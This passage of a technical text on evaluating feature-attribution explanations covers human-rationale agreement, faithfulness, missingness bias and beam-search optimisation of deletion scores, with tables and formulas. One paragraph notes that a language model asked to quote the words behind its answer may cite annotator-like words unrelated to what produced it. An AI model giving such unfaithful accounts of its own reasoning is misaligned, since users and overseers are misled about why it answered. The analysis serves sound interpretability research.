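| Gradient, mean | 0.614 | 38.0 | 0.187 | 49.3 | 0.725 | 39.2 |
| Ablation | 0.537 | 55.2 | 0.091 | 69.0 | 0.710 | 52.2 |
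| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 56.1 | 0.168 | 65.8 | 0.716 | 53.0 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.1 | 0.127 | 59.0 | 0.745 | 42.2 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 | 57.0 | 0.118 | 64.5 | 0.620 | 55.5 |
| Random order | 0.297 | 56.1 | 0.079 | 49.3 | 0.573 | 56.5 |

On e-SNLI and the tweets, the methods that agree best with people also do best on faithfulness. The link is loose, though. Ablation agrees with people much better than a random order does on e-SNLI, but it is hardly more faithful by this measure. On the film reviews, no method clearly beats a random order on faithfulness, yet the gradient methods more than double its agreement. (The faithfulness of Shapley sampling on e-SNLI equals the random figure down to the standard deviation, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

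Atanasova and colleagues conclude that agreement with human rationales should not substitute for faithfulness. But their overall ranking, in which gradient methods come first or second in every case, averages all five properties, including human agreement. A method can therefore rank higher because its explanations match human rationales, even if they are no more faithful.

The mean gradient's success seems to contradict the planted-token tests, where it did badly on BERT. Its scores here are almost identical to those of the L2 norm for all three kinds of network. The most likely reason is that the software took absolute values before averaging, which would remove the problem with signs.

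The most useful warning is that attributions from untrained networks also matched the human rationales better than a random order did. With the L2 norm of the gradient, agreement on e-SNLI was 0.502 for the trained LSTM, 0.410 for the untrained LSTM and 0.297 for a random order. On the film reviews, the figures were 0.108, 0.106 and 0.079. More than half of the improvement over a random order on e-SNLI, and nearly all of it on the film reviews, therefore appeared in networks that had learned nothing about the task. Comparing the trained LSTM only with a random order would have made the whole improvement look as if the method had found evidence that the network had learned to use.

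The explanations of better classifiers did not always agree more with human rationales. Atanasova and colleagues suggest a link between classification performance and agreement because BERT usually had the highest agreement. On the tweets, however, the convolutional network's gradient explanations reached an agreement of 0.816, although BERT was the better classifier.

### What justifies a label and what produces it

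The main objection to using rationales as reference answers is that people mark what justifies the label, while an attribution should show what the model used. The two differ most when the model relies on a shortcut, which is when a developer most needs the attribution. In the example with Doe, a perfectly faithful method loses half its F1 because it correctly identifies what caused the prediction.

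ERASER's results show that networks can classify well without the marked words. On e-SNLI, a model that classifies from its own selection of words scored 0.903 without training on rationales, though the selected words had a token F1 of only 0.379 against the human marks. Training on the rationales raised the token F1 to 0.692 but the classification score only to 0.917. On the film reviews, the model scored slightly higher without rationale training (0.920) than with it (0.914). Other words evidently support nearly the same accuracy, although some of that accuracy may come from information the selector conveys through its choice of words, as L2X did with the switch feature.

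One reply is that some users want evidence for a conclusion and don't need an account of the model. The medical professionals who marked trial reports for ERASER took 31 minutes per document. A system that pointed to the sentence reporting a treatment's result would save a doctor time, however the system had found its answer. Overlap with human annotations is the right score for such a system, but presenting the sentence as the model's reason is harmful. Atanasova and colleagues make the related assumption that people find an explanation easier to understand if it resembles human reasoning.

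Rationales can also improve training, their original purpose. Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each training review with one highlighted passage removed, and required the classifier to be less sure of the label on the copy than on the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the 1,600 training reviews were marked, accuracy was 91.7%.

Mathew and colleagues trained networks to direct their attention to the highlighted words. BERT's accuracy on HateXplain rose from 69.0% to 69.8%, and it got better at separating abusive from normal posts that mention a particular community. But its attention matched the annotators' highlights less closely, with AUPRC falling from 0.778 to 0.626. In a recurrent network, AUPRC rose from 0.643 to 0.841, while comprehensiveness barely changed, moving from 0.278 to 0.281. The recurrent network's attention had moved to the words people mark,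 but there was little sign that its predictions depended more on the words it ranked highest. It resembles the X-ray networks that Baniecki and colleagues tuned to move their heatmaps into the radiologists' masks.

*Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) trains another recurrent network on the same rationales and scores it against them. Once a network has trained on rationales, its agreement with them partly measures how well it learned to imitate annotators.

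The same problem is worse for language models that explain themselves. A model can learn from human writing which words people cite as reasons, so if a user asks it to quote the words behind its answer, the quotation may match an annotator's marks regardless of what produced the answer. A better test of the model's claim would be to change or delete the quoted words and check whether the answer changes.

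### Deleted words and missingness bias

Tests that delete words can change a model's output simply because the input is damaged, a problem Hooker and colleagues found with blanked pixels. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies this effect, called missingness bias. In its opening example, an image classifier correctly detects a brain tumor, but masking parts of the scan that do not contain the tumor changes the prediction to "healthy".

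The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class on damaged inputs ($q$) and on intact ones ($p$):

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If a model splits its predictions evenly between "healthy" and "tumor" on intact scans but predicts "healthy" for 80% of masked ones, the bias is 0.19 with natural logarithms.

Such a shift distorts comprehensiveness. If deleting any five words from a tweet moves the prediction towards "neutral", an attribution that ranks five irrelevant words first will get a good score on a positive tweet. Sufficiency is even more vulnerable, because it keeps only a few words of the text. In Mathew and colleagues' results, one network had an average sufficiency of −0.082 with LIME, so it was on average more confident given five words than given the whole post. ERASER reports scores for a random order for comparison, which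 helps because some of the same distortion affects any order.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged. They fit a linear map from the model's raw class scores $z$ to corrected scores $Wz + b$, so that the corrected prediction on a damaged input matches the original prediction on the intact one. The correction works best when separate maps are fitted for different amounts of damage. They tested it on medical images, tables and exam questions, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering the questions. On chest X-rays, the bias fell from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.027 after retraining the model on damaged images. On a breast-cancer table, it fell from 0.102 to almost zero, whereas the tree model's built-in handling of missing values raised it to 0.213.

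The measure is imperfect. If 60% of cases are healthy and the damage removes all the evidence, the best guess is "healthy" every time, but the formula gives a model that makes this guess a bias of 0.51.

The evidence that the correction improves explanations is also weaker than the evidence that it reduces the bias. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency with the corrected model. But sufficiency is a deletion score, so a model that is more robust to deletion can score better even if the ranking is no more accurate. Comparing the rankings with planted evidence would avoid this circularity.

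### Optimising the score directly

Deletion scores have another unusual property. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that anyone who can run the model can search for the ranking with the best possible score. They combined the two scores into one target, comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and optimised it with a beam search:

1. Try each word of the sentence in first place and keep the 100 best choices.
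2. Extend each of these with every remaining word in second place, and again keep the 100 best.
3. Continue until every word has a place.

This works because the target is a sum with one term for each length of the list, so the search can score an unfinished ranking. On short sentences from film reviews, the search took 4.4 seconds each, slightly less than LIME.

They then tested how well the winning rankings found planted evidence. They gave reviews random labels and tied the labels to an added word, an added sentence, or replacements such as "a" for one class and "the" for the other. The table gives the combined deletion score on a normally trained classifier, followed by precision on classifiers trained on the planted evidence. In these versions, each class had its own cue.

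| Method | Deletion score | Added word | Added sentence | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Ablation | 0.469 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.218 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random order | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

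Zhou and Shah interpret these results as support for the beam search. It was competitive on the planted evidence and did well on most other deletion measures, so they found little sign that its performance came from a quirk of the formula. They ask why anyone who accepts the score as the definition of a good explanation would use LIME instead.

The table also supports a less favorable view of the deletion score. The gradient is far behind on deletion, but it finds added sentences better than the beam search does. The beam search had its clearest win, 0.92 against 0.84 for LIME, when only one class had an added sentence. Deleting that sentence produces a typical text of the other class. When both classes have an added sentence, deleting it produces a text with none, which the classifier never saw in training. The deletion score therefore predicts success best when deletion produces texts like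 those in the training data.

The same search cannot solve the planted test, because the score depends on which words the researcher planted, and the attribution method does not have this information. Human rationales are also hidden from the method at test time, but a network can learn to predict them. ERASER includes a pair of BERT models that share no weights. The first learns from human rationales to select sentences, and the second classifies the text from those sentences. On FEVER, the selected sentences reached a token F1 of 0.812. The selector would get the same overlap score if someone presented its selections as a different classifier's reasons.
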